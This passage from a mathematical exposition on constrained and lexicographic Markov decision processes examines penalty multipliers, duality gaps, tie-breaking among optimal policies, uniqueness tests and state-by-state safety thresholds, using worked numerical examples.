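Making λ larger than necessary is harmless in exact arithmetic, but on a computer it can cause rounding to erase the reward. Standard double-precision numbers near 10¹⁷ are 16 apart. With λ that large, adding a reward of 5 to a penalty of 10¹⁷ would leave the total unchanged, and the program could no longer break ties by reward. Solving the ranked objectives one after another avoids such large weights.

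### When the curve has no first stretch

The finite slope at C_min depends on the model having finitely many states and actions. Suppose an agent makes one decision, choosing any speed v from 0 to 1, with reward v and cost v². A policy with expected cost C then has expected reward at most √C, even if it randomises over speeds, because the average of v² is never less than the square of the average of v.

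A strict ranking makes the agent stand still, at cost 0 and reward 0. A penalised agent chooses its speed v to maximise v − λv². For λ ≥ ½, its best speed is 1/(2λ), which gives a cost of 1/(4λ²). Increasing λ brings the cost closer to 0, but no finite λ makes it 0. The strict ranking has no optimal multiplier because the curve R = √C is vertical at C = 0.

With d = 0, the dual bound is 1/(4λ) for λ ≥ ½, which approaches the constrained optimum of 0 as λ grows. There is no duality gap, but no finite λ makes the bound equal 0.

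If the agent can choose speeds only in steps of 0.1, the curve has straight pieces again. The first piece runs from standing still to a speed of 0.1, which adds a reward of 0.1 and a cost of 0.01, so its slope is 10 and any λ above 10 reproduces the ranking. With steps of 0.01, λ has to exceed 100. A designer who tunes a penalty on a coarse model can therefore lose the strict ranking just by refining the model.

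Rentmeesters, Tsai and Lin explain in *Theory of lexicographic multi-criteria optimization* how ranked optimisation differs from optimisation restricted to proper Pareto optima. Roughly, these are solutions at which no objective can improve at an unlimited rate relative to what the others lose. Standing still is not a proper Pareto optimum here, because the reward gained per unit of cost grows without limit as the speed approaches zero.

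For budgets above zero, however, the curvature ensures that the penalised problem selects only the constrained optimum. At d = 0.25, the curve has slope 1, so the penalised objective is v − v². Its only maximum is at v = 0.5, where the cost is exactly 0.25. If the curve is instead made of straight pieces, a finite penalty is enough to recover the strict ranking, but for most budgets above zero the penalised problem also has solutions other than the constrained optimum.

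### Equal values without equal policies

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the constrained problem and its dual have the same optimal value even when states and actions are continuous, assuming discounting, bounded rewards and Slater's condition. The problem is not convex in the action probabilities, so the usual theorem for convex programs doesn't apply directly. The proof uses the best reward as a function of the thresholds. This function is concave by the mixing argument above, because occupancy measures form a convex set. Concavity and Slater's condition together imply that the two optimal values are equal.

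The result also holds approximately for policies represented by a neural network. Paternain and colleagues show that if the network can match any policy's action probabilities to within ε in every state, the normalised occupancy measures differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.001 in the action probabilities can grow to 0.1 in the occupancy measures. A sufficiently flexible network makes the loss as small as desired.

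The theorem shows that the primal and dual values are equal, but the paper's discussion also describes the constrained, dual and penalised problems as "essentially equivalent" when the gap is zero, and states that solving the dual gives the solution of the constrained problem. This does not follow for policies, as the running example shows at d = 1.5. The example satisfies the theorem's assumptions once the costs and rewards at A and B are divided by γ, which cancels the discounting. The primal and dual values are both 2.5, but the policies that maximise R − 5C include one that earns 0 and one that earns 5 by exceeding the budget. A zero gap means that some maximiser solves the constrained problem, but a solver for the penalised MDP may return a different maximiser.

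The theorem also depends on randomisation. If only deterministic policies are allowed at d = 1.5, the best reward within the budget is 0. The dual value remains 2.5, because for each λ some deterministic policy maximises R − λC. The duality gap is therefore 2.5. With the cautious, moderate and bold policies and a budget of 3, the gap is 5.8 − 4 = 1.8.

Uncertainty about the transitions can create a duality gap even when the agent randomises at every step. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two states, home and away. At home, the agent can stay or try to leave. If it tries to leave, it remains at home with an unknown probability p between 0.25 and 0.75. From away it always returns home. Each step at home earns a reward of 1, and each step away earns 1 toward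 a separate requirement. Both totals have a discount factor of 0.5, and each is evaluated at its own worst p. The worst p is 0.25 for the reward, since the agent then leaves most often, and 0.75 for the requirement.

The paper reports a gap of 21/22 when the total must be at least 1. That figure is wrong because no policy can meet this requirement. Even an agent that always tries to leave can guarantee a total of only 2/9. The example still works if the requirement is lowered to 1/9. The paper's formulas then give a best constrained reward of 1.700 and a dual value of about 1.727, a small gap of about 0.027.

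The gap arises because no single probability of trying to leave suits both worst cases. An agent that tosses a fair coin once, at the start, and then either always stays or always tries to leave guarantees 1/9 on the requirement and earns 1.727 in the worst case, which is exactly the dual value. If p were known, the recovery formula would give a stationary policy with the same occupancy measure, which would try to leave with probability 8/17 if p is 0.75 and 8/19 if p is 0.25. When p is unknown, a stationary policy must use the same probability in both cases. It needs 8/17 to meet the requirement, and it then leaves home too often when p is 0.25.

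Whether there is a gap therefore depends on which policies the agent may use. Ma and colleagues note that another group proved strong duality for robust constrained problems with a different class of policies. They also caution that a gap does not by itself prevent algorithms that adjust λ during learning from finding the optimum.

The equality between thresholded and constrained objectives does not rely on duality, so it survives the gap.

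## Ties: equal sets of optimal policies, different policies returned

Reward can affect a safety-first ranking only where policies tie on safety, and a threshold creates such ties. The policies of the running example form a square with sides p_A and p_B, and only one corner has the minimum cost. With a threshold of 1.5, an eighth of the square ties. Half of it ties with a threshold of 2, and all of it with a threshold of 3 or more. Gábor and colleagues mention Asimov's laws of robotics as a ranking of this sort. In their version, a robot defends humans first, then itself, and serves humans last, though Asimov put obedience ahead of self-defence. Without a threshold on danger to humans, few actions would tie under the first law, so the robot would rarely serve anyone.

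Reward breaks most of these ties, but several policies may still tie for the highest reward. Two solvers can then return different policies from the same optimal set, so a designer who switches formulations and sees new behaviour may wrongly conclude that the formulations have different optimal policies.

These final ties are separate from the extra maximisers of the penalised objective R − λC, which may not solve the constrained problem.

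### Where final ties come from

Two optimal policies can have the same occupancy measure and differ only in states that the agent never visits. Suppose the agent at A could also enter a side room at a cost of 5, where it would choose between a safe and a risky action and earn nothing. No optimal policy enters the room, so the recovery formula doesn't determine the choice inside it, and software needs a separate rule. *Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (Jiang and Ye, 2024) chooses uniformly among the actions. This is harmless if the model is right, but if the model is wrong and the agent ends up in the room, it takes the risky action half the time. The action with the lowest expected future cost is therefore a better default.

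Policies with different occupancy measures can also have the same C and R. Suppose the agent can play safe at A in two ways, by stopping or by turning back, both with cost 0 and reward 0. With d = 2, it takes the risk at B and plays safe at A, so

x(A,stop) + x(A,turn back) = ½.

Every way of dividing this ½ gives C = 2 and R = 5. The optimal multipliers at d = 2 range from 2 to 5, so a positive multiplier does not guarantee a unique optimum.

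Such ties can involve actions in different states. If the risky action at A earned 10 instead of 4, each unit of cost would yield 5 units of reward in either state. With d = 2, every policy with p_A + p_B = 1 would then be optimal. If A and B were two neighbourhoods, one solver might return a policy that puts all the avoidable risk on A, and another might return one that puts it all on B.

Finally, policies with the same best reward can have different costs. Add a reckless action at B with cost 3 and reward 10, which is as rewarding as the risky action but more harmful. If q_B is the probability of taking it,

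C = 1 + p_A + p_B + 1.5q_B

R = 2p_A + 5(p_B + q_B).

With a budget of 4, the best reward is 7. To achieve this, the agent must take the risky action at A and never take the safe action at B, but it can mix the risky and reckless actions at B in any proportion. The cost is then 3 + 0.5q_B, so the costs of optimal policies range from 3 to 3.5. This kind of tie is the most worrying for a safety requirement, because a solver may return a policy that causes avoidable harm without increasing the reward.

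### Ties in cost require a zero multiplier

**If two optimal policies have different costs, every optimal multiplier is zero.**

If some optimal multiplier were positive, complementary slackness would force every optimal policy to spend the whole budget, so they would all cost d.

With randomised policies, zero is the only optimal multiplier exactly when d is above C_peak, the lowest cost that allows the maximum reward. The next table shows this for the example with the reckless action. Adding that action does not change the best-reward curve, so C_peak is still 3.

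| Budget d | Optimal multipliers | Costs of optimal policies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 to 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 to 2 | 3 |
| 3.2 | 0 | 3 to 3.2 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 to 3.5 |

A reported multiplier of 0 doesn't prove that optimal policies differ in cost. At d = 3, a solver may report 0 even though positive multipliers are also optimal and all optimal policies have the same cost. Knowing that 0 is the only optimal multiplier doesn't prove it either. At d = 4 without the reckless action, 0 is the only optimal multiplier, but there is only one optimal policy.

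The same argument works for each of several budgets separately. Yu proves a version for long-run average costs that holds even if the dual program has no optimal solution. In this version, if some optimal solution is below one of the limits, the multiplier for that limit tends to zero along any sequence of dual solutions whose values approach the optimum.

The result depends on randomisation. Suppose the earlier cautious, moderate and bold policies, with costs of 0, 2 and 5, have rewards of 4, 4 and 9. If the agent cannot mix them and the budget is 3, the cautious and moderate policies are both optimal and have different costs, although removing the budget would raise the reward to 9. If the agent can mix them, neither is optimal, because following the bold policy with probability 3/5 and the cautious one otherwise gives an expected reward of 7 and an expected cost of 3, which is the whole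 budget.

### How algorithms choose among tied policies

Algorithms may break ties in ways that have nothing to do with safety. Jiang and Ye's algorithm, which learns a constrained MDP from samples, goes through the state-action pairs and discards each one whose removal does not noticeably lower the estimated best reward. The remaining pairs identify one optimal vertex, and the algorithm keeps to that vertex so that new samples do not make it switch between tied solutions.

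In the example with the reckless action and d = 4, the cost after this elimination step would depend on the order of the list. If the risky action at B came before the reckless one, the algorithm would discard the risky action, because the reckless action alone still allows a reward of 7. The agent's cost would then be 3.5. If the reckless action came first, the cost would be 3.

Other algorithms change the objective so that only one solution remains. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, add a small bonus for entropy (a measure of how random the agent's choices are) and a small term in the multiplier, and prove that the modified problem has exactly one solution. If the agent can stop or turn back at A, that solution must give the two actions equal probability, because swapping them leaves the problem unchanged.

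The entropy bonus also splits probability equally between the risky and reckless actions at B when the budget is d = 4. No policy can exceed this budget, so the multiplier is zero and cost doesn't affect the agent's choice. As the bonus shrinks, the agent's expected cost approaches 3.25. The agent takes the more harmful action half the time only because mixing the two actions increases entropy.

### Minimising cost once more

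The remedy is to add a third stage. After finding the effective budget b and the best reward R*(b), solve

minimise Σ c(s,a) x(s,a)

subject to

- the flow equations and x ≥ 0,
- Σ c(s,a) x(s,a) ≤ b,
- Σ r(s,a) x(s,a) ≥ R*(b).

In the example with the reckless action and d = 4, this gives a cost of 3 and rules out the reckless action.

The third stage can't change C_min, which the first stage finds without using reward. It can't change the best reward either, because it compares only policies that achieve it. It only removes policies from the optimal set, and it removes the same ones under both formulations, so the thresholded and constrained objectives still have the same optimal policies. The thresholded ranking now compares cost clipped at the threshold, then reward, then unclipped cost.

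When d is at or below C_peak, all optimal policies have the same cost and the third stage has no effect. When d is higher, the third stage always gives a cost of C_peak, so a designer who has already solved the two programs for C_peak has the answer. Raising d further then no longer adds more harmful policies to the optimal set.

Operations researchers often get the same result from a single program by adding a small bonus for unused budget. Mavrotas and Florios (2013), in *An improved version of the augmented epsilon-constraint method (AUGMECON2)*, use this to avoid weakly Pareto optimal solutions, which another solution may match on some objectives and beat on the rest, although none beats them on every objective. Taking the reckless action every time when d = 4 is a solution of this kind. With one cost, the method maximises

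R + e(d − C)/w

where w is the range of costs and e is between one in a million and one in a thousand. The bonus is a penalty of e/w per unit of cost, on top of the budget. With w = 2 and e = 0.001, the penalty is 0.0005. The best-reward curve gains at least 2 units of reward per unit of cost until it becomes flat, so the agent never gives up reward to earn the bonus. If the last rising piece of the curve had a slope below 0.0005, it would.

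For several constrained objectives, Mavrotas and Florios give each bonus a tenth of the weight of the one before it, so that the solver breaks ties roughly in order of rank. This does not guarantee the order, because a gain on one objective can outweigh a loss on the objective ranked above it if the loss is less than a tenth of the gain, with each measured as a fraction of its objective's range. Solving one program per objective avoids this problem.

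*Nonlinear Perturbation of Linear Programs* (Mangasarian and Meyer, 1979) shows more generally that one can perturb the objective of any solvable linear program, even with a nonlinear function, so that every solution of the new problem still solves the original one. The entropy bonus lacks this property in the example because it gives every action some probability, including the safe action at B, so the resulting policy earns slightly less than 7.

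### Breaking ties in long-run averages

In a finite discounted model, the third stage always has a solution, for the same reason that some policy always attains C_min. This is less obvious for long-run average costs with infinitely many states. Yu studies problems that minimise a main cost subject to limits on several others. A solution is lexicographically optimal if, among the solutions with the lowest main cost, it has the lowest value of the first limited cost, then of the second limited cost, and so on.

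Yu proves that a lexicographically optimal solution exists under three conditions. Some solution must meet all the limits at a finite main cost, at least one cost must grow without bound outside a sequence of expanding compact sets, and the transitions must satisfy a technical condition that replaces continuity. The proof builds a sequence of nested sets. The first contains the solutions with the lowest main cost, and each later set keeps those that minimise the next cost. To show that no set is empty, Yu takes solutions whose costs approach the minimum and replaces each with one that has a stationary policy and does at least as well on every cost. A subsequence of these replacements converges to a solution that attains the minimum.

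In this theorem, a solution is a policy paired with a starting distribution, so the designer can choose where the agent starts. Yu notes that when the start is fixed, a constrained average-cost problem may have no optimal stationary policy, even with finitely many states and actions, and cites a counterexample by Derman.

A two-state example shows how this can happen. In state 1, the agent can stay, with reward 1 and cost 1 per step, or leave for good to state 2, where reward and cost are both 0. The average cost must be at most ½. An agent that starts in state 1 and never leaves exceeds this limit. A stationary policy that leaves with any positive probability at each step eventually leaves, so its average reward is 0. Tossing a fair coin once, at the start, to decide whether to stay forever or leave earns ½, but the agent must remember the result. If the designer may choose the starting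 distribution, a stationary policy can also earn ½ by starting the agent in each state with probability ½ and always staying there. Yu's theorem therefore does not guarantee an optimal stationary policy when the starting state is fixed, as it is for a robot that has to start at its charging station.

### Testing whether a tie matters

The constraints of the third stage describe the whole optimal set, so we can use them to find out how much it matters which optimal policy a solver returns. We choose a quantity f(s,a) that matters but is not part of the objectives, such as noise or energy use, and minimise and maximise Σ f(s,a) x(s,a) subject to those constraints. If the two results are equal, every optimal policy has the same expected total of f.

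Suppose that turning back at A blocks traffic and stopping does not. With d = 2, the expected number of blockages ranges from 0 to ½ over the optimal set, so the designer can rank avoiding blockages below reward and select the policy that always stops. With d = 4, the expected number is 0 for every optimal policy, because the agent takes the risk at A every time and never uses either safe action.

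Biologists apply the same test to models of metabolism and call it flux variability analysis. Their linear programs balance the production and consumption of each chemical, much as the flow equations balance visits to each state. In *Computationally efficient flux variability analysis*, Gudmundsson and Thiele (2010) solve two programs per reaction, one to minimise its rate and one to maximise it. Only the objective changes from one program to the next, so they start each search from the previous solution. With the GLPK solver, this cut the time for a human model with 3,820 reactions from about 37 minutes to 12.5 seconds. A designer could test every state-action pair of an MDP in the same way.

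Their runs also include solutions that achieve at least 90% of the optimum. For an MDP, a fixed shortfall ε is better, because adding a constant to every reward changes which policies reach 90%. Any ε above zero can make the range slightly wider than the true one, but the dual program limits the error. In its notation, the shortfall in reward equals λ(d − C) + Σ x(s,a) g(s,a), where g(s,a) is how much worse an action is than the best one for the penalised reward. No term is negative, so x(s,a) can be at most ε/g(s,a). In the running example with d = 2 and λ = 3, the risky action at A has g = 2, so with ε = 0.001 the agent can take it at most 0.0005 times on average.

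### Testing whether the optimum is unique

Solving one more linear program is enough to find out whether any occupancy measures tie for the optimum. The test comes from Appa's *On the uniqueness of solutions to linear programs* (2002), and Lahiri's *The Non-Substitution Theorem, Uniqueness of Solution and Convex combinations* (2024) describes the steps. The program maximises, over the optimal set, the sum of the variables that are zero in the solver's solution. If the maximum is 0, the solution is unique. Otherwise, the program returns another optimum. In the example with the reckless action and d = 4, a solver might return the policy that takes the risky action in both states. The maximum is then ½, which the agent reaches by always taking the reckless action at B.

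The test can fail in two ways:

- The solution must be a vertex. If a solver divides the safe choices at A equally between stopping and turning back, the variables that are zero in its solution are zero in every optimum, so the test wrongly reports a unique solution.
- Unspent budget must count as a variable. With d = 3.2, a solver might return a policy that takes the reckless action at B with probability 0.4 and spends the whole budget. No other optimum uses an action that this one doesn't, but some leave up to 0.2 of the budget unspent.

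Even a correct result applies only to the occupancy measure. The policy is unique only if the agent also visits every state where it has a choice of actions.

Mangasarian's 1979 paper on unique solutions of linear programs gives exact conditions for uniqueness that do not require a vertex. Mangasarian and Recht quote one of them in *Probability of Unique Integer Solution to a System of Linear Equations*. Applied to a reward, the condition is that an optimum is unique if and only if every move away from it violates a constraint or lowers the reward. When d = 4, shifting probability from the risky to the reckless action at B does neither, so the optimum is not unique.

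Lahiri gives a new proof of another of Mangasarian's conditions, that an optimum is unique if and only if it stays optimal after any sufficiently small change to the objective. A tied optimum can therefore stop being optimal after an arbitrarily small change. If an estimation error raised the reward of the reckless action from 10 to 10.001, taking it every time would become the only optimum at d = 4, and the third stage could no longer rule it out. Allowing the reward to fall short by 0.01 in the third stage would rule it out again and bring the cost down to just under 3.

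A solver's dual solution can sometimes prove uniqueness without solving another program. According to *On the feasibility of generalized inverse linear programs* (2025), an optimum is unique exactly when it is a vertex and some dual solution is strictly complementary to it. For a constrained MDP, strict complementarity means that every unused action has a positive gap g(s,a), and that λ is positive if the policy uses the whole budget. If the solver's dual solution fails this test, the optimum may still be unique, because another dual solution may pass. In the running example with d = 3, the optimum is unique, and λ = 1 proves it. But a solver that returns a vertex of the dual program will return λ = 0 or λ = 2, and both fail. λ = 0 fails because the policy uses the whole budget, and λ = 2 fails because it gives the unused safe action at A a gap of zero.

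### Degenerate and non-unique optima

Solvers often warn about degeneracy, which is easy to confuse with a tie. A vertex is degenerate if more constraints hold with equality there than are needed to fix its position. In the running example with d = 2, we can plot each policy by its values of x(A,risky) and x(B,risky). Three boundary lines meet at the optimum, (0, ½), because the agent never chooses the risky action at A, always chooses it at B and uses the whole budget. Two lines would fix the point, so it is degenerate, but it is still the only optimum.

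The example with the reckless action and d = 4 shows the opposite case, in which an optimal vertex is not degenerate but other policies are optimal too. The reckless action adds a third coordinate, so three planes are enough to fix a point. At the optimum where the agent always takes the risky action, exactly three constraints hold with equality, because the agent never plays safe at A, never plays safe at B and never takes the reckless action.

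Degeneracy in one program corresponds to ties in its dual. Tijssen and Sierksma (1995), in *Balinski-Tucker Simplex Tableaus*, extend the definition of degeneracy from single vertices to whole optimal sets and prove that the dimension of a program's optimal set equals the number of surplus constraints at the optimal set of its dual. At d = 2 there is one surplus line, so the multipliers form a one-dimensional set, the interval from 2 to 5. A degenerate optimum is therefore a reason to distrust a single reported multiplier, but it does not imply that the policy is ambiguous.

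The terminology adds to the confusion. Jiang and Ye write that "non-degeneracy" in research on online linear programming is the assumption that a program has a unique solution. A designer who looked for ties by checking for degenerate vertices would raise a false alarm at d = 2 and could miss the reckless action at d = 4.

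## Starting states and thresholds applied state by state

The thresholded and constrained objectives have the same optimal policies only if C and R are defined the same way in both, including the starting distribution. The proof that the optimal sets are equal uses each policy's C and R, both expected values with the starting state drawn from μ. Many papers on ranked objectives compare policies from every state instead, and many algorithms apply the threshold separately in each state. A designer who solves the constrained problem with a linear program and the ranked problem with such an algorithm may get different policies, even without a tie.

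### One budget shared between two states

In the running example with a budget of 2, the best policy takes the risk at B, plays safe at A and earns 5. The unavoidable cost at the start is 1, which leaves an average of 1 for A and B. The two obvious ways to turn this budget into a limit on future cost in each state both give the wrong policy.

| Limit | p_A | p_B | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| total cost of 2 from the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
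| future cost of 2 at A and at B | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| future cost of 1 at A and at B, no randomising | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| future cost of 1 at A and at B, randomising | ½ | ½ | 2 | 3.5 |

A limit of 2 in each state doesn't count the cost of 1 that the agent has already incurred, so the total comes to 3. Giuseppi and Pietrabissa's algorithm has this fault. A limit of 1 counts the earlier cost, but the agent can't save its allowance at A, where risk brings little reward, and use it at B, where risk brings a lot.

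No other limit shared by the two states does better. With a limit of ℓ, where ℓ is at most 2, an agent that randomises takes the risk with probability ℓ/2 in both states, for a total cost of 1 + ℓ. Any ℓ above 1 violates the budget. The limits that work are 0 at A and 2 at B, which average 1. We can find such limits by computing the expected cost of any optimal policy from each state, but this requires solving the constrained problem first.

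A designer may still want a limit in every state. If A and B are neighbourhoods, the policy that earns 5 puts all the avoidable risk on B. A designer who wants the expected cost to be at most 1 in each neighbourhood should set a limit for each and accept a reward of 3.5. A program with only the budget row limits the average to 2 and does not impose these separate limits.

### The recursive clipped value

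Gábor and colleagues wanted the ass to plan by dynamic programming, which computes the value of each state from the values of the states that may follow. This method requires a recursive formula for the clipped food total.

Let F be the required total, V(x) a policy's expected discounted food total from state x, and v(x) = min(F, V(x)) the clipped value. If the ass eats r(x) in state x and moves to state y with probability P(y|x), then

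v(x) = min(F, r(x) + γ Σ P(y|x) V(y)).

This is not a recursion for v, because the right side contains the unclipped V. Since V(y) is never less than v(y), replacing V with v can only lower the right side, which gives

v(x) ≥ min(F, r(x) + γ Σ P(y|x) v(y)).

Gábor and colleagues define a new value, here called w, that satisfies this relation with an equals sign:

w(x) = min(F, r(x) + γ Σ P(y|x) w(y)).

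It follows that w(x) ≤ v(x). If w(x) = F, the ass gets at least F from x, so a policy that passes the recursive test is satisfactory. But a satisfactory policy can fail the test.

One cause is chance, as with the ass that eats 40 units on half of its runs and nothing on the other half. Discounting can have the same effect without chance. Let F = 20 and γ = 0.99, and suppose the ass spends one step walking, without eating, to a plate from which its discounted total is 21. Its total from the start of the walk is 0.99 × 21 = 20.79, which is above F. But the recursion cuts the 21 to 20 before discounting, so it gives 19.8, which is below F.

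The inequality comes from the 2004 revision of the paper. According to a note on its first page, Peter Geibel pointed out a problem in how the original version turned the constrained problem into an unconstrained one.

Gábor and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, some policy is optimal in every state, and they state that the theorem covers the ass's problem. But even in the revised version, clipping can violate one of those conditions, monotonicity, which requires that raising the values of later states in the ranking never lowers the value of an earlier one.

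Suppose the ass has two options at a state y. The first brings in 20 units of food and loses three plates, and the second brings in 19.5 units and loses none. From y, the first option ranks higher because only it reaches the threshold of 20. If the ass instead starts at a state x and eats 1 unit just before reaching y, the totals are 1 + 0.99 × 20 = 20.8 and 1 + 0.99 × 19.5 = 20.305. Both are clipped to 20, so the second option ranks higher because it loses no plates. No policy is therefore optimal from both x and y, even when we measure food by the recursive value. An algorithm that works backwards from y would choose the first option, which loses three plates unnecessarily when the ass starts at x. Tercan and Prabhu study shortcomings of thresholded methods in reinforcement learning and propose fixes.

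### A sufficient condition that is not necessary

Geibel (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning for MDPs with Constraints*, states that if a policy's expected cost is at most d from every state, it is also at most d from any starting distribution, because the cost from a distribution averages the costs from individual states. A policy can meet the limit for a given starting distribution and still exceed it from some states, so a method that enforces the limit in every state will generally find a policy that is feasible but suboptimal.

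Suppose the running example has no start state and the agent begins at A or B with probability ½ each, with a budget of 1. The optimal policy has a cost of 0 from A and 2 from B, so it meets the budget on average but exceeds it from B. The best policy that meets the budget from both states earns 3.5, while the optimal policy earns 5.

Geibel's remedy for the lost reward is to tune the clipping level until the policy is satisfactory. But a single level for all states cannot recover the policy that earns 5 in the example, for the same reason that a shared limit ℓ cannot. Tuning is necessary anyway when the constraint limits a cost, because the recursion needs non-negative gains. Geibel therefore adds a constant to every step's negated cost, and it is then unclear how far to move the threshold.

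Geibel compared the recursive method with linear programming and two other methods on randomly generated MDPs with 2 to 50 states. The recursive method gave less stable results and worse trade-offs than the linear program. The published curves plot reward against the probability of exceeding a cost limit, but Geibel reports similar results for expected cost. The linear program's policies rarely randomised, so randomisation explains little of its advantage on these problems.

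Another method in the comparison adds the cost so far to the state. The agent then knows how much cost it has incurred, which would correct the mistake of allowing 2 at both A and B, but it still would not know how to divide the remaining budget. In the running example, the agent has incurred a cost of exactly 1 whether it reaches A or B, so the extra information changes nothing. The right choice at A depends on how much risk the agent would have taken at B, which it will not visit on this run. The method also multiplies the number of states, and it performed worst in Geibel's experiments.

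### Slack in every state

Wray and colleagues apply slack state by state. Their algorithm computes the best value of the top-ranked objective in each state and keeps the actions whose values are within η of it, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards. It then optimises the next objective over the remaining actions.

If the designer is willing to lose δ in total, Wray and colleagues set

η = (1 − γ)δ.

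An agent that loses η at every step loses η + γη + γ²η + … = η/(1 − γ) = δ in total. The loss is provably at most δ from every state, which is a stronger guarantee than a limit on the loss from one starting distribution. The bound still holds if something pushes the agent into a state it would not normally visit.

The drawback is that the rule assumes the agent uses its allowance at every step, forever. In the running example with γ = 0.9, we divide the costs and rewards at A and B by 0.9 to cancel the discounting. A slack of 1 from the start gives the agent a total budget of 2 and a reward of 5. The local rule turns the same slack into η = 0.1 per step. The risky action costs 2/0.9, or about 2.2, more than the safe one, so the rule excludes it in both states and the agent gets a reward of 0. This happens because the rule reserves most of the slack for later choices, even though the agent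 has only one real choice to make.

Increasing the reward for the risky action at B from 10 to 1,000 would raise the optimal value to 500 but leave the local rule's value at 0. Miura and colleagues note that the local rule can be arbitrarily worse than an optimal policy, a result they attribute to Pineda and colleagues.

Wray and colleagues say that designers can relax the bound in practice. In the example, raising η has no effect until it reaches 2.2, when both risks become available together and the agent takes both, at a cost of 3. No value of η leads it to take the risk only at B.

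Miura and colleagues compared the local rule with their own method, which measures slack only from the start state. They set the local rule's η to the whole slack δ, which makes its limit the looser of the two. They tested both methods on three simulated racetracks, where the objectives were to finish quickly, change speed little and avoid unsafe places. On one track, the local rule did not give up any time to improve the other two objectives, but the two methods still had similar results on those objectives. On the other tracks, the two methods had similar values, but the local rule's values fluctuated more as the slack grew. The loss can therefore be small in practice, though the rule does not guarantee it.

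### Optimality from every state

A strict ranking of objectives has none of these problems. Shakerinava and colleagues prove this for finite lexicographic MDPs in which every objective has a discount factor below 1. For each state and action, they list the expected total for each objective if the agent takes that action and then behaves optimally. A policy is optimal from every state exactly when it always takes an action whose list ranks highest. Since each state has at least one such action, some deterministic policy is optimal from every state.

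With one cost and one reward, we can see why by first finding the lowest expected cost from each state and keeping only the actions that allow it. Any policy that uses only these actions has the lowest possible cost from every state. This leaves an ordinary MDP with fewer actions and a single reward, which has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every state. The lowest-cost way to continue from A doesn't depend on the cost the agent has already incurred or what it would do at B, so there is no budget to divide.

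The discounting assumption excludes the paper's "Safety First" case, where the top-ranked objective is the probability of avoiding disaster. A disaster counts the same whenever it happens, so this objective has a discount factor of 1. The two steps still work in a finite model if the reward is discounted, because always taking a cost-minimising action minimises the total cost even without discounting, as long as costs are non-negative.

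For the constrained case, Shakerinava and colleagues cite *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. Recall its two-state example, in which an agent on the left can stay or move right. Let β be the probability of starting on the left and p the probability of staying there. Then

main reward = 1 − βp

safety reward = 1 − 2β + βp.

The safety reward must be at least 0, so p must be at least (2β − 1)/β. Since the main reward falls as p rises, the optimum for β above ½ is

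p* = (2β − 1)/β.

This is ⅓ at β = 0.6, ⅔ at β = 0.75 and 1 at β = 1, so no stationary policy is optimal for every β. The policy for β = 0.75 satisfies the constraint at β = 0.6, but earns 0.6 where 0.8 is possible. The policy for β = 0.6 violates the constraint at β = 0.75, where its safety reward is −0.25.

"Optimal from every start" can mean optimal from each state taken alone or optimal from every mixture of starting states, and the example shows that these differ. An agent that is certain to start on the left must always stay, and one that starts on the right has no choice to make, so the policy that always stays is optimal from each state alone. But at β = 0.75 it earns 0.25, while the optimum is 0.5. This can't happen in an ordinary MDP, because the best value from a mixture of starting states is the average of the best values from each. In a constrained problem, mixing the starting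 states lets the agent offset harm from one with safety from another.

The same is true when the agent in the running example begins directly at A or B with a budget of 1. Taking the risk half the time in both states is optimal when the agent always starts at A, where it earns 2, and when it always starts at B, where it earns 5. If the agent is equally likely to start at either state, this policy earns 3.5, but the optimum is 5.

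### Which axioms each objective breaks

Shakerinava and colleagues explain the contrast with two axioms about preferences between gambles. Independence requires that mixing each of two gambles with the same third gamble does not reverse the preference between them. Continuity requires that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y. Strict rankings violate only Continuity, while constrained objectives violate both.

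A strict ranking violates Continuity because it allows no exchange of cost for reward. Let X and Y both have cost 0, with rewards of 5 and 3, and let Z have cost 1. Continuity requires some mixture of X and Z to tie with Y. But any mixture with a chance of Z has a positive cost and ranks below Y, and the only other mixture is X itself, which ranks above Y.

For constrained objectives, the source is Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. They use four possible histories, named after two moves to the left or right:

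| History | Main reward | Safety reward |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

The expected safety reward must be at least 0. An even mixture of RL and RR meets this requirement and LL does not, so the mixture is preferred to LL. If the mixture and LL are each combined half and half with RR, both results are feasible, but the one made from LL has the higher main reward, 0.5 compared with 0.25. The preference has reversed, which violates Independence.

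Their example for Continuity mistakenly treats RR as infeasible, though RR has a safety reward of 1. Using LR as the worst of the three gambles fixes the example. Let X be the even mixture of RL and RR, with a main reward of 0.5, and Y the even mixture of LR and RR, with a main reward of 0. Both have a safety reward of 0. X is better than Y, but mixing any amount of LR into X makes it infeasible and therefore worse than Y.

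A thresholded ranking belongs with the constrained objectives here. It violates Independence, as the earlier example at d = 1.5 showed, and it also violates Continuity. At d = 2 in the running example, taking the risk only at B ranks above playing safe everywhere, which ranks above taking both risks. Mixing any amount of the third policy into the first raises the cost above 2, so the mixture ranks below playing safe everywhere.

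Independence lets an agent plan one branch at a time, because the best choice at A does not depend on what would happen at B. Without independence, a thresholded ranking may have no policy that is optimal from every state. At d = 2, the best policy starting from A takes the risk there, because its future cost of 2 clips to the threshold, but the best policy from the start state plays safe at A. If policies can randomise, the running example has a policy that is optimal from every state only when d is at most 0 or at least 3. At those values, the threshold either clips no cost or excludes no policy.

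This includes d = 1, where the strict, thresholded and constrained objectives have the same optimal policies from the start state. With a threshold of 1, the agent may take the risk half the time when the policy is judged from A, but never when it is judged from the start state. Tercan and Prabhu require an optimal policy to be best from every state, so by their definition a thresholded problem may have no optimal policy, even when the constrained problem with the same d has one.

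### When the starting distribution changes

Because the constrained optimum depends on the start, a designer needs to know what happens if the agent starts somewhere else. In the running example, let q be the probability of reaching B, which has been ½ so far. Since the agent has no choice in the start state, q acts as a starting distribution over A and B with a budget of 1 left to spend. The totals become

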